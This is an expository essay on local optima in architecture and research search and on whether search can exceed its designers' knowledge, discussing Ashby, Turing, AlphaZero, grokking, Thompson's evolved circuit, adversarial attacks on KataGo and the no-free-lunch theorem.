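# Local optima in the search for AI architectures, and whether search can exceed its designers' knowledge

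## Search, scores and local optima

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Engineers design the network's structure, and a training procedure then adjusts the weights until the network does well on examples. AI systems are therefore partly designed and partly found by search. Automated methods can search for the structure as well, and researchers themselves often try one change after another and keep what helps. It is an open question whether such searches can find structures or procedures that their designers could not have written down, and what stops them when they fail. One commonly suspected cause is the local optimum, a candidate that no available change improves even though a better one exists further away.

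The searches used to build an AI system differ in what they change. Gradient descent changes a network's weights. At each step it calculates, for every weight at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's error on a batch of training examples, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The trained network carries out a procedure, or learned solution, that nobody wrote down.

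Architecture search varies a network's components, the connections between them and, for an agent built on a language model, the program around the model, while gradient descent sets the weights. Neural architecture search (NAS) automates this process. *Local Search is State of the Art for NAS Benchmarks* (White, Nolen and Savani, 2020) describes its simplest form. Local search starts from a random architecture, trains every architecture that differs from it by one operation or one connection, moves to the best of them, and repeats until none is better than the current one or the computing budget runs out.

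Search over research ideas is much looser. Researchers, and lately language-model agents, propose a change, test it in an experiment, and keep or drop it. Nobody has a list of all the candidates, and a single change can be anything from a new value for a constant to a new kind of layer.

These searches are nested. Scoring one architecture usually means training it by gradient descent, and one research idea may change which architectures an automated search can consider. One step of an outer search can require many thousands of steps of an inner one, so trying elsewhere when the outer search gets stuck can take a lot of computation.

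### Three yes/no choices

Suppose a designer must decide whether to include each of three components in a network. If 1 means that a component is included and 0 means that it is left out, 010 is the design with only the second component. The eight possible designs form the *search space*. The designer compares them by the share of test questions that each network answers correctly after training, and this score is the *objective*. The training run and the test that produce the score are the *evaluator*. The designer also chooses a *move set*, the changes that the search can make in one step. Here each move adds or removes one component, so every design has three neighbours.

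*Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (2025) defines a *fitness landscape* as a search space, a function that scores its members, and a rule for which members count as neighbours. The word "fitness" comes from biology and here means only the score. In the example, a higher score is better. Gradient descent works with an error, where lower is better, and the same definitions apply with high and low swapped.

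| Design | Score | Best design one change away | Steepest climb ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.60 | 010 (0.58) | 000 |
| 001 | 0.50 | 000 (0.60) | 000 |
| 010 | 0.58 | 110 (0.62) | 111 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 110 (0.62) | 111 |
| 011 | 0.54 | 111 (0.70) | 111 |
| 101 | 0.52 | 111 (0.70) | 111 |
| 110 | 0.62 | 111 (0.70) | 111 |
| 111 | 0.70 | 110 (0.62) | 111 |

Steepest hill climbing scores all the neighbours of the current design, moves to the best one if it beats the current design, and otherwise stops. Starting from 100, it compares 000 (0.60), 110 (0.62) and 101 (0.52), moves to 110, and from there reaches 111. Starting from 001, it compares 000 (0.60), 101 (0.52) and 011 (0.54) and moves to 000, where it stops because all three neighbours score lower (0.55, 0.58 and 0.50). Six of the eight starting designs lead to 111, and the other two, 000 and 001, lead to 000.

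So 111 is the *global optimum*, the best design in the whole space, and 000 is a *local optimum*. Formal definitions usually count 111 as a local optimum too, since none of its neighbors is better, but the term ordinarily means a point like 000. *Nearest-Better Network for Visualizing and Analyzing Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) defines the *basin of attraction* of an optimum as the set of candidates from which a given local search reaches it. The basin of 000 contains two candidates.

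Basins depend on the climbing rule as well as on the scores. *First-improvement vs. Best-improvement Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes* (2012) compares steepest climbing with a rule that saves tests by taking the first improvement it finds. Under the second rule, the order of testing matters. If the search always tests the first choice, then the second, then the third, the designs that end at 000 are 000 and 100. If it tests them in the opposite order, they are 000, 001, 010 and 011, which is half of the space. 000 is the local optimum in every case, but the chance of ending there changes.

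A *plateau* is a group of neighbouring candidates with equal scores. Suppose 010 scored 0.60, the same as 000, instead of 0.58. A climb that moves only to higher scores would still stop at 000, but one that also accepts equal scores could move to 010, then to its neighbour 110, and then to 111.

Real scores, unlike those in the table, also depend on chance. Training the same architecture twice can give two different results, so White and colleagues model each score as a random draw. Suppose each measured score in the example had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. If each design were measured once, 010 would score above 000 about one time in four, and the search would leave the trap by mistake. Noise can also create false traps, when an unlucky run makes a better neighbour look worse.

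### Wright's picture of 1932

The metaphor of hills and valleys comes from genetics. The American biologist Sewall Wright introduced it in a paper for the Sixth International Congress of Genetics in 1932 to explain his mathematical theory to biologists who did not read much mathematics. *A Shifting Terrain* (Dietrich and Skipper, 2015) describes two kinds of drawing in that paper. One shows networks for two to five genes, in which each corner is a combination of gene variants and each line is a single genetic change. The network for three genes is a cube with eight corners, the same shape as the space of eight designs above. The other is a contour map in which height represents fitness.

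Wright's network for five genes has 32 combinations, each one step from five others and two steps from ten. For a real species, he estimated on the order of 10^1000 combinations, of which any living population occupies a vanishingly small fraction. *Sewall Wright’s adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008) quotes the passage that made his landscape picture famous. On rugged ground, "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but higher peaks may lie across valleys. Wright saw the problem of evolution as how a species gets from a lower peak to a higher one, and he thought this required some process of trial and error beyond selection.

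He had explained the cause of the valleys a year earlier in a letter to the British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher, writing that some mutations are harmful alone but beneficial together. The same is true of changes to the design 000. Adding only the first component lowers the score by 0.05 and adding only the second lowers it by 0.02, but adding both raises it by 0.02. When the effect of one change depends on another, geneticists call it epistasis.

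Dietrich and Skipper report that Fisher was not persuaded. He replied that stable peaks should become rarer as the number of genes grows, and he thought a single peak with ridges was more likely. Pigliucci objects to the drawing itself. Wright acknowledged that a true map would need about 9,000 dimensions, and gene combinations can't be arranged on a flat sheet so that the contour lines mean what they mean on a map of mountains. Intuitions from such a sheet are therefore a poor guide to the real space. The cube of eight designs has the same weakness. A design there is a trap if none of its three neighbors is better, whereas with a thousand yes/no choices, none of its thousand neighbors can be better. Wright's picture provided the vocabulary for describing how a search gets stuck, but it is not evidence that any particular search does.

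### A local optimum belongs to a move set

If the designer can change either one or two answers in a step, each design has six neighbours instead of three. The best neighbour of 000 is then 110, at 0.62, and the next step reaches 111. Every other starting design is either 111 itself or one step away from it. So 000 is no longer a local optimum, although the designs and their scores are the same as before.

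Whether 000 is a local optimum therefore depends on which moves are allowed. It is one under single changes, but not under changes of up to two. Hansen and Mladenović (2003), in *A Tutorial on Variable Neighborhood Search*, base a method on the general fact that a candidate can be locally best under one set of moves but not another, while a globally best candidate is locally best under all of them. Their method switches to a different set of moves when the current one yields no improvement. Jones, in *One Operator, One Landscape*, goes further and treats each kind of move as having its own landscape, so a search with several kinds of move takes place on several landscapes at once. Aleti, Wallace and Wagner (2019), in *Is perturbation an effective restart strategy?*, illustrate how the same problem and search space can look smooth under one set of moves and jagged under another.

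Hansen and Mladenović give a practical example from clustering, the task of sorting data points into groups so that each point lies close to the centre of its group. Two traditional methods search by making small moves. One shifts a single point at a time between groups, and the other alternates between recomputing the centres and reassigning points to the nearest one. On large problems with many groups, both could produce very poor solutions, with errors sometimes above 100 per cent relative to the solution used for comparison. With the data and objective unchanged, adding one new move that jumps a centre to the position of a data point improved the results very substantially.

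A new kind of move helps only if it lets the search leave a local optimum for a better design. If the designer allowed *exactly* two changes per step, a climb from 000 would go to 110 and stop there, because changing two answers at a time keeps the number of yes answers even, and 111 has three.

Allowing more moves tends to reduce the number of local optima. White and colleagues derive a formula for the extreme case in which each candidate's score is random and unrelated to its neighbours' scores. Among *n* candidates with *s* neighbours each, the expected number of local optima, including the global optimum, is *n*/(*s* + 1). For eight designs, that gives two if only single changes are allowed and about 1.1 if one or two changes are allowed. The table also has two local optima with single changes.

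Allowing larger changes gives the search more neighbours to check at each step. With a hundred yes/no choices, a design has 100 neighbours under single changes, 5,050 if pairs are allowed as well, and 166,750 with triples. Hansen and Mladenović warn that moves of three or more changes can make a search so slow that, on small and medium problems, a method guaranteed to find the best answer would often finish sooner. Larger moves become impractical much sooner when checking each neighbour requires a training run. White and colleagues ran a local search in a popular architecture space where each candidate has 136 neighbours, and 100 training runs were not enough to complete one full step. If any change is allowed, every candidate is a neighbour of every other, so the only local optima are global ones, but steepest climbing then has to test the entire space.

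### Getting out

Most methods for escaping a local optimum keep the small moves and add something to them.

With *restarts*, the search abandons the current candidate and begins a new climb elsewhere. In the example, a climb by single changes from a random design has a 3 in 4 chance of reaching 111, so three independent climbs have only a 1 in 64 chance of all missing it.

*Random acceptance of worse steps* lets a search sometimes move to a lower-scoring candidate. The best-known version is simulated annealing, which Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, modelled on a solid cooling slowly into a low-energy state. The search accepts worse candidates freely at first and more rarely as the run goes on. A step from 000 to 010 lowers the score by 0.02 but brings 110 within reach.

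*Populations* keep many candidates at once, so the search does not depend on one climb. They may also combine candidates. For example, joining the first answer of 100 to the last two of 010 makes 110. Wright's own solution was of this kind. He imagined a species split into small, partly isolated groups that drift at random until one reaches the slope of a higher peak.

Each of these methods uses some evaluations on candidates that look worse than the best one found so far. Exploitation means trying to improve the best known candidate, and exploration means trying unknown parts of the space. When the number of evaluations is fixed, doing more of one leaves fewer for the other. Pure exploitation stops at 000 after scoring four designs. Pure exploration samples at random, without using earlier results to choose the next candidate.

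Researchers disagree about how far from a local optimum to search. Hansen and Mladenović observe that in many problems the local optima lie fairly close together, so a good one can help locate better ones. They advise searching near it first and moving farther away only when that fails. Aleti and colleagues tested a related method, which makes a random change to a stuck candidate and climbs again from the result. In experiments on 14,000 landscapes, they found that even large changes did not work well where neighbours tend to have similar scores, and they recommend restarting from a random point as the default.

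They also argue that most practical problems are of that kind, since a small move usually leaves most of a candidate unchanged. In a logic puzzle with 100 variables and three variables to a clause, for example, reversing one variable leaves about 97 per cent of the clauses untouched. The two recommendations rest on different regularities, the first in where good candidates lie and the second in how scores vary between neighbours, and a landscape may have both. A designer who doesn't know in advance whether either is present has to use part of the search to find out.

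## What it means for a search to exceed its designer

A search that escapes a local optimum finds a better candidate, but its designer might have been able to write that candidate down without searching. In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?*, Ashby (1952) asked whether a chess-playing machine could go beyond what its designer could have written down. W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

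Ashby supposed that the machine and its designer look equally far ahead, so that the machine could not win just by examining more moves. Beyond that distance both have to judge whether a position is good, and he asked whether the machine could come to judge better than the man who built it.

### Ashby's argument

Suppose the designer uses his own judgement of chess to write rules for choosing moves. If a move is good for reasons he can't see, his rules will leave it out or rank it below the moves he likes, and a machine that follows only those rules will miss it too.

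Ashby then adds a source of random variation, which changes the machine's play regardless of the designer's opinion. Most of the changes make the play worse. But the random source doesn't tend to avoid moves the designer can't see, so some of the variants will include them.

The last step is feedback. The machine plays games, keeps the variants that win and drops the rest. The designer only has to be able to tell who won, which the rules of chess determine, so he doesn't have to judge individual moves. He provides the search space, the move set and the evaluator, but the search produces the final candidate, and over many games it can accumulate good play that he could not have supplied.

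Ashby developed the idea in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. There he answers a critic who argues that a device can do no more than its designer, because it can select only what he made it to select. Ashby compares the critic to a medieval engineer who concludes from the principles of levers and pulleys that no machine could amplify a man's power. A stoker shovelling coal can keep a whole factory running without breaking any law of physics, because his small effort releases the much larger energy in the coal.

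Selection can also work in two stages. In Ashby's example, a man who needs a plumber knows of two, Brown and Green, and chooses Green. His secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, so with a single word the man has brought about a far more selective choice than his own.

He also had a working machine, the homeostat, which consisted of four connected boxes, each with a needle. It was designed to bring all four needles to rest stably at the centre. Whenever they failed to settle there, the machine changed its internal settings and tried again. Ashby had supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, without working out which of them would restore stability in any given situation.

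Ashby concludes from these examples that such a system's intelligence exceeds its designer's, but the examples are too weak to support that. A garden sieve, another of his examples, separates more stones than the gardener would care to pick out by hand, but nobody would call it a better judge of stones. The secretary's directory already contained the number because somebody had compiled it. The argument establishes only that a person who can state a test can obtain something that passes it without knowing in advance what that will be. Krippendorff makes the same point about chess in *Intelligence Amplification*. If the programmer lists all the good moves, the computer can be no better than he is, but if it generates its own alternatives and records which ones succeeded, he doesn't need to know them all.

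Whether a search can exceed its designer's knowledge depends on the test used to judge its results. Chess is a good example because recognising a win is much easier than finding a winning move. If the designer can't tell a good result from a bad one, feedback will only preserve the designer's mistakes.

### Does it need randomness?

Ashby also presented the chess question in March 1952 at one of the Macy conferences, a series of meetings in New York among mathematicians, engineers, biologists and social scientists. Two engineers in the audience doubted that the random source contributed anything.

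Julian Bigelow, who had helped to build John von Neumann's computer at Princeton, objected that randomness adds no information. He was right about the random source taken alone, because noise from a vacuum tube is unrelated to chess and can't indicate which moves are good. Ashby writes in a later paper that any long enough random sequence contains every answer. He calculates that collisions between molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce a given short equation, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second. They produce false equations just as readily. He concludes that producing ideas is easy and that genius lies in discarding the bad ones.

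But Bigelow's objection doesn't defeat the argument, because the argument doesn't depend on the noise being informative. The information comes from the outcomes of the games the machine plays. The next section discusses how much information those outcomes can provide.

Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that systematic enumeration would work as well as randomness, since a machine could try every variant in a fixed order and keep the winners. This is also correct. Randomness is only one way to include moves the designer can't see, because a complete list includes them too. The homeostat itself drew its settings from a list, a printed table.

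In practice the choice can matter a little. Alan Turing discussed it in 1950 with a puzzle: find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only answer is 81. A search that starts at 51 and counts upwards finds it on the 31st try, while a search that picks numbers at random and may repeat itself needs 149 tries on average. Turing still preferred the random method for learning machines, because he expected many satisfactory solutions and thought an ordered search might begin with a long stretch that contains none.

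Neither method gets far in a large space. Ashby considered a problem with a thousand components and a hundred options for each. If only complete combinations can be tested, there are 100^1000 of them, too many to test at any conceivable speed. If each component can be chosen independently of the others, 100,000 tests are enough, which takes a little over a day at one test per second. This independence is the absence of epistasis. Ashby hoped that real problems would be closer to the easy case, since many natural systems change smoothly and divide into parts. He thought chess was an unusually bad case, because moving one piece by one square can abruptly change the value of a position.

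The 1952 argument shows that a search is not, in principle, limited to its designer's judgement, but it gives no reason to expect that a particular search will finish.

### Lovelace, Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The contrary view goes back to the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She said it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Later writers often stated this as a general law, that a machine can do *only* what people know how to order it to do. Turing pointed out that Lovelace didn't write "only". He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she was describing that particular machine, and that her remark did not rule out machines that learn.

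Turing answered the general law by saying that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. He anticipated the objection that the surprise was a creative act of his own and reflected no credit on the machine, and replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act. He also thought the law rested on a mistake to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

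The second part concerned learning. Turing proposed building a simple "child" machine and teaching it, and he expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. He compared finding a good child machine to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

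In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a program that played checkers (draughts), reported that a computer could learn to play the game better than the person who programmed it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, took such programs as proof that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers" (*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, 1960). In his account, the programmer lists the features of a position that matter, such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and the machine uses the record of past games to work out which weighting of those features best separates wins from losses. The list is fixed, but Wiener thought the weightings and the resulting tactics showed originality. He also noticed that these programs were clumsy in the endgame, because they used one strategy throughout and different features matter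 when few pieces are left.

Samuel disagreed with Wiener in print four months later. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Samuel argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He does not seem to have changed his mind. In later comments in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he called another of Wiener's essays level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 paper.

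Samuel took this side even though his own program had outplayed him. He was writing about where the program's behaviour came from, while Wiener was writing about whether the programmer could foresee or follow it. Samuel had put in the features and the learning rule, and every weighting followed from these and the games played, but he could not have stated the good weightings beforehand. Both men could be right if "put in" covers whatever follows from the instructions and the games. Read that way, the phrase places no limit on how well the machine plays.

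### Four senses of "exceed"

Someone who says that a search has exceeded its designer may mean only that the designer did not anticipate the result. This is a weak standard, because even a program that discovers nothing can meet it. Turing described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its answers to untried numbers from those it had already given. Programs are often unpredictable simply because nobody can carry out all the steps in their head.

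The claim may instead be that the result performs better than the designer. This can be measured, although the answer depends on the task, the opponents and the time allowed. A calculator is better at arithmetic than the engineer who designed it, even though the engineer could have written out every step. Ashby meant to exclude such cases with his condition that both players look equally far ahead.

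A stronger claim is that the designer could not have specified the result. This is almost never true if the designer has unlimited time. For example, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so such a designer could work them all out. To be worth testing, the claim has to be limited to what the designers could have stated before the search, using the published literature and a realistic amount of time. Even then the claim is counterfactual, so the best evidence is usually how far people got when they tried to write a solution by hand.

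Finally, the designer may be unable to understand the result afterwards. Wiener accepted that people might be able to understand any machine "sooner or later", but warned that this could come long after the machine had finished its task. So a judgment that the designer cannot understand a result holds only for a given date and amount of effort. Whether the designer can understand a result is also independent of whether they could have specified it. A mathematician may look for a proof for years without success and then follow someone else's in an afternoon.

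The four cases below come out differently.

| Case | Not anticipated | Performs better than the designer | Designer could not have specified it | Designer cannot understand it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero at chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Network for modular addition | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thompson's evolved circuit | Yes | Only under the conditions of the test | Yes | In part |
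| Superhuman Go programs | Yes, including their weakness | Yes in ordinary play, no against one kind of attack | Yes, but they lack something people could have specified | In part |

### AlphaZero

The AI company DeepMind published the program AlphaZero in 2017. Its designers gave it the rules of chess but no human games or advice on strategy. It began by playing at random against itself. A neural network learned to predict which moves a look-ahead search would choose and who would win. The improved network then guided the next round of searches.

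AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading conventional chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. People had spent years developing and testing Stockfish's method of judging positions. Stockfish also examined about 60 million positions per second, compared with about 60,000 for AlphaZero, so AlphaZero did not win by examining more positions. The result is good evidence that AlphaZero's designers could not have specified what its network learned, since the best attempt to write such knowledge down lost to it.

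It does not quite answer Ashby, because 60,000 positions per second is still far more than a person can examine. AlphaGo Zero, a related program for the board game Go, provides a closer test. When DeepMind's researchers switched off its look-ahead, so that the network chose each move from the current position alone, they rated it at 3,055 on their scale. An earlier program, which used look-ahead to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, was rated 3,144. A machine that looks no moves ahead can therefore play about as well as one that beat a professional. However, the network had trained on moves chosen by a look-ahead search, so some of its judgement comes from that earlier calculation.

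Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people could learn chess concepts from AlphaZero. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from positions that illustrated it, and if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same types. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

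The grandmasters' first attempts are as informative as their improvement, because grandmasters know far more chess than AlphaZero's programmers and still missed many of the moves. The improvement suggests that AlphaZero had learned some things that experts didn't know but could learn. However, four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and the experiment counted AlphaZero's own choice as the correct answer. A grandmaster could learn to pick the same moves without understanding what the network's internal pattern represents, and most of what the network computes remains unexplained.

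### A network that adds with waves

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, so on a twelve-hour clock 9 plus 5 is 2. Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 positions, showing it 30 per cent of the possible sums. The network first memorised these and failed on the others. Much later in training, it answered almost all of the others correctly.

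The researchers then worked out that the network had learned to represent each number as an angle, using its sine and cosine. To add *a* and *b*, it used the identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* and the matching one for sines, which is equivalent to turning the hand of the clock through one angle and then the other. It scored each possible answer *c* by the cosine of the angle between *c* and the sum, which is largest when the two match.

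With a single wave that goes round the clock once, the right answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score almost the same, about 0.998. The network therefore added up the scores from several waves of different frequencies, which all peak at the right answer and tend to cancel out elsewhere. When the researchers removed these frequencies from the network, its performance collapsed, but removing the others did no harm. This is much stronger evidence that the network works this way than a resemblance between its weights and a textbook formula.

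Nobody had programmed the network to use trigonometry, and the researchers did not expect it to. But the network did not outperform anybody, since a programmer can do modular addition perfectly in one line of code. People could also have specified its method. The identities are taught in schools, and Andrey Gromov's *Grokking Modular Arithmetic* (2023) gives explicit formulas for the weights of a small network that solves the same problem with waves. Gromov had trained networks for comparison, and hindsight makes specification look easier than it was, but everything required was in the literature before the search began. The case shows that gradient descent can find an orderly procedure that nobody wrote down, but not that it can find one that nobody could have written down.

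### Thompson's circuit

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary search to configure a field-programmable gate array, a chip containing a grid of simple logic cells whose functions and connections can be reset by loading a string of bits. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other.

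He allowed no clock, the regular pulse by which digital circuits normally keep time. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while a single cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, so the circuit had to measure long intervals with very fast parts. The search kept 50 configurations at a time, loaded each onto the real chip, scored its output, and bred the next generation from the better ones by recombination and mutation. After several thousand generations and a few hundred thousand tests, it found a circuit that did the task. Wiesner's systematic enumeration would have had to work through 2^1800 configurations, a number with more than 500 digits.

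Only about a third of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those had no connection through which they could have affected the output in a normal digital circuit, but fixing them at a constant value made the performance worse. The circuit used physical properties of the chip that digital designers deliberately ignore. Thompson could not have specified it, because he would have needed to know how those particular pieces of silicon behaved, and no manual records that. Thompson and Paul Layzell later explained much of how the circuit worked, but not all.

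It is unclear whether the circuit was better than an engineer's. No conventional design was known that did the task with so few cells and no clock, though the task is routine with a clock. The evolved circuit also worked less well when Thompson moved it to a different part of the same chip, or when the temperature changed much. An engineer would normally insist that a design survive such changes, but the score did not include them, so the search did not favour circuits that did.

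### Go programs that lose to a simple trick

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned largely by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, and it is far stronger than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat it. This program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, but lost to human amateurs.

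In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo behaves as though the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. A reasonably experienced human player would see the danger many moves earlier. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help.

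KataGo gets better results than its designer against ordinary opponents, and most of its judgement is beyond what anyone could have specified. But every competent player can see when a large group is about to run out of empty points, and the search did not reliably find this ability. A system can thus exceed its designers' knowledge in most respects without containing all of it. Average results don't reveal such a gap because the positions in which it matters seldom arise in self-play or against opponents who play normally.

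The gap has also been hard to close. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on positions from the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different architecture. They trained new attackers that beat all three.

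## Where the added knowledge comes from

Samuel held that a machine outputs only what people put into it. Several mathematical results seem to support him. The best known is the no-free-lunch theorem, which compares how well different searches do on average.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) consider a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. They define a search as a rule that picks an untested candidate based on the candidates tested so far and their scores. They prove that all such rules do equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates. If the aim is a high score, hill climbing does no better on this average than walking downhill or picking at random.

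Let *a* be the search rule, *f* a function that scores each candidate, and *d* the sequence of scores from the first *m* tests. The theorem is that the sum of P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) over all functions *f* is the same for every rule *a*.

An example with three candidates shows why. Suppose A, B and C can each score either 0 or 1, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions from candidates to scores. One search always tests A, then B, then C. Another uses its first result to choose its second test. It tests A, then tests B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0.

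| Scores of A, B, C | Scores seen by the fixed search | Scores seen by the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The adaptive search does better on the second function and worse on the third. Across all eight functions, each search produces every possible sequence of scores exactly once. Both therefore find a 1 on the first test for four functions, on the second for two, on the third for one, and never for the remaining function.

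The same must be true of any other rule that never tests a candidate twice. Anyone who knows the rule and the scores in order can work out the function. The rule determines which candidate came first, so the first score belongs to that candidate. The rule and that score determine which candidate came second, and so on. Two different functions therefore can't produce the same sequence of scores. There are eight functions and eight possible sequences, so every sequence occurs once. The argument works for any number of candidates and scores.

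### Why the average doesn't describe real problems

The theorem gives every function equal weight. Among the four functions in which A scores 1, B scores 1 in two and 0 in the other two, so knowing A's score doesn't help predict B's. Likewise, in a larger space, the scores of two designs that differ in one small detail are as unrelated as the scores of two designs with nothing in common.

Almost none of these functions could serve as an evaluator in practice. With 100 yes/no choices there are about 10^30 designs, so a function that scores each design 0 or 1 is a list of about 10^30 bits. An evaluator has to fit on a computer, so it needs a description much shorter than that, and only a tiny fraction of such lists have one.

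*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact conditions under which the theorem holds when some functions are more likely than others, and concludes that real problems can't be expected to meet them. In essence, a function must stay equally likely however its scores are shuffled among the candidates. For the table of eight designs in the first section, all 40,320 ways of arranging its eight scores would have to be equally likely. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that, apart from a few extreme cases, no such theorem holds for functions of real numbers. This result matters less in practice because computers store numbers with finite precision.

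Wolpert and Macready show that a search's average performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is likely to meet, so some searches can still be better than others in practice. Finadium's *“No Free Lunch” algos*, a summary of a later paper by Wolpert, gives an example from machine learning. Engineers commonly choose between learning methods by keeping the one that does best on data held back from training. Without an assumption about which problems are likely, choosing the one that does *worst* is just as good. A designer can still prefer hill climbing, but that preference is an assumption about the world and cannot come from logic alone.

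Search methods that perform equally can still perform well. Even if all functions are equally likely, 916 random tests have about a 99.99 per cent chance of finding a candidate in the top 1 per cent, because the chance of missing the top 1 per cent every time is 0.99^916, or about 1 in 10,000. But with 100 yes/no choices, the top 1 per cent contains about 10^28 designs, and useful designs may be far rarer than 1 in 100.

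### Conservation of information

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer. He and the electrical engineer Robert Marks used the no-free-lunch theorem to develop a measure of how much a search improves on blind search. In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), they compare *p*, the chance that a blind search succeeds, with *q*, the chance that a given search succeeds. The problem's difficulty, or endogenous information, is −log₂ *p* bits. The difficulty that remains for the given search, or exogenous information, is −log₂ *q* bits. The difference, log₂(*q*/*p*), is the *active information*, which they interpret as the knowledge about the problem that somebody built into the search.

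Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9. A thief who tries eight of its 100,000 combinations opens it with probability 0.00008, or 13.6 bits. If the thief learns from a tip that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and eight tries succeed with probability 0.00256, or 8.6 bits. The tip is therefore worth 5 bits. A false tip would have negative value, because the thief would do better guessing blindly.

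They also analyse a version of a well-known demonstration by the biologist Richard Dawkins, which turns random letters into the phrase "Methinks it is like a weasel". There are about 10^40 strings of that length, far too many for blind search. But the program in this version locks each letter as soon as it is right, so a search that tries A in every open position, then B, and so on will find any phrase within 26 tries. The program can lock the right letters only because the programmer typed in the phrase, so in this case the search does return exactly what somebody put into it.

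Dembski and Marks conclude much more broadly that it is a mistake to describe any evolutionary algorithm as creating new information. In *The Search for a Search* (2010), they argue that even a designer who can choose a good search without knowing the answer must first find that search. As Mind Matters (2025) summarises the argument, finding the right guidance is at least as hard as solving the original problem.

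If the average chance of success over all searches is *p*, then at most a fraction *p*/*q* of them can have a chance of *q* or better, since otherwise the average would be higher than *p*. In the lock example that fraction is 1 in 32, so someone who picks a search at random has at most a 1 in 32 chance of getting one as good as the search with the tip. Multiplying that by 0.00256, the chance of success with the tip, gives 0.00008, which is the average chance, so picking the search blindly gains nothing.

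In *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015), the biologist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English object that the average counts as searches even processes that ignore the scores or deliberately move to worse candidates. They imagine a climber that starts from a random sequence of 1,000 DNA bases and moves to the best of its 3,000 neighbours. After one step, its chance of having reached the best sequence of all is about 3,001 times that of a single random draw, whatever the landscape.

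This comparison overstates the climber's advantage, because the climber has tested 3,001 sequences and the random draw only one. English also simulated climbs on a landscape of unrelated scores, and they typically ended at a sequence that scored higher than 99.98 per cent of all sequences. But a climber that takes one step and then checks its new neighbours has tested about 6,000 sequences, and the best of 6,000 random ones would on average do equally well. Dembski and Marks's measure allows for this by counting *Q* blind tests as about log₂ *Q* bits.

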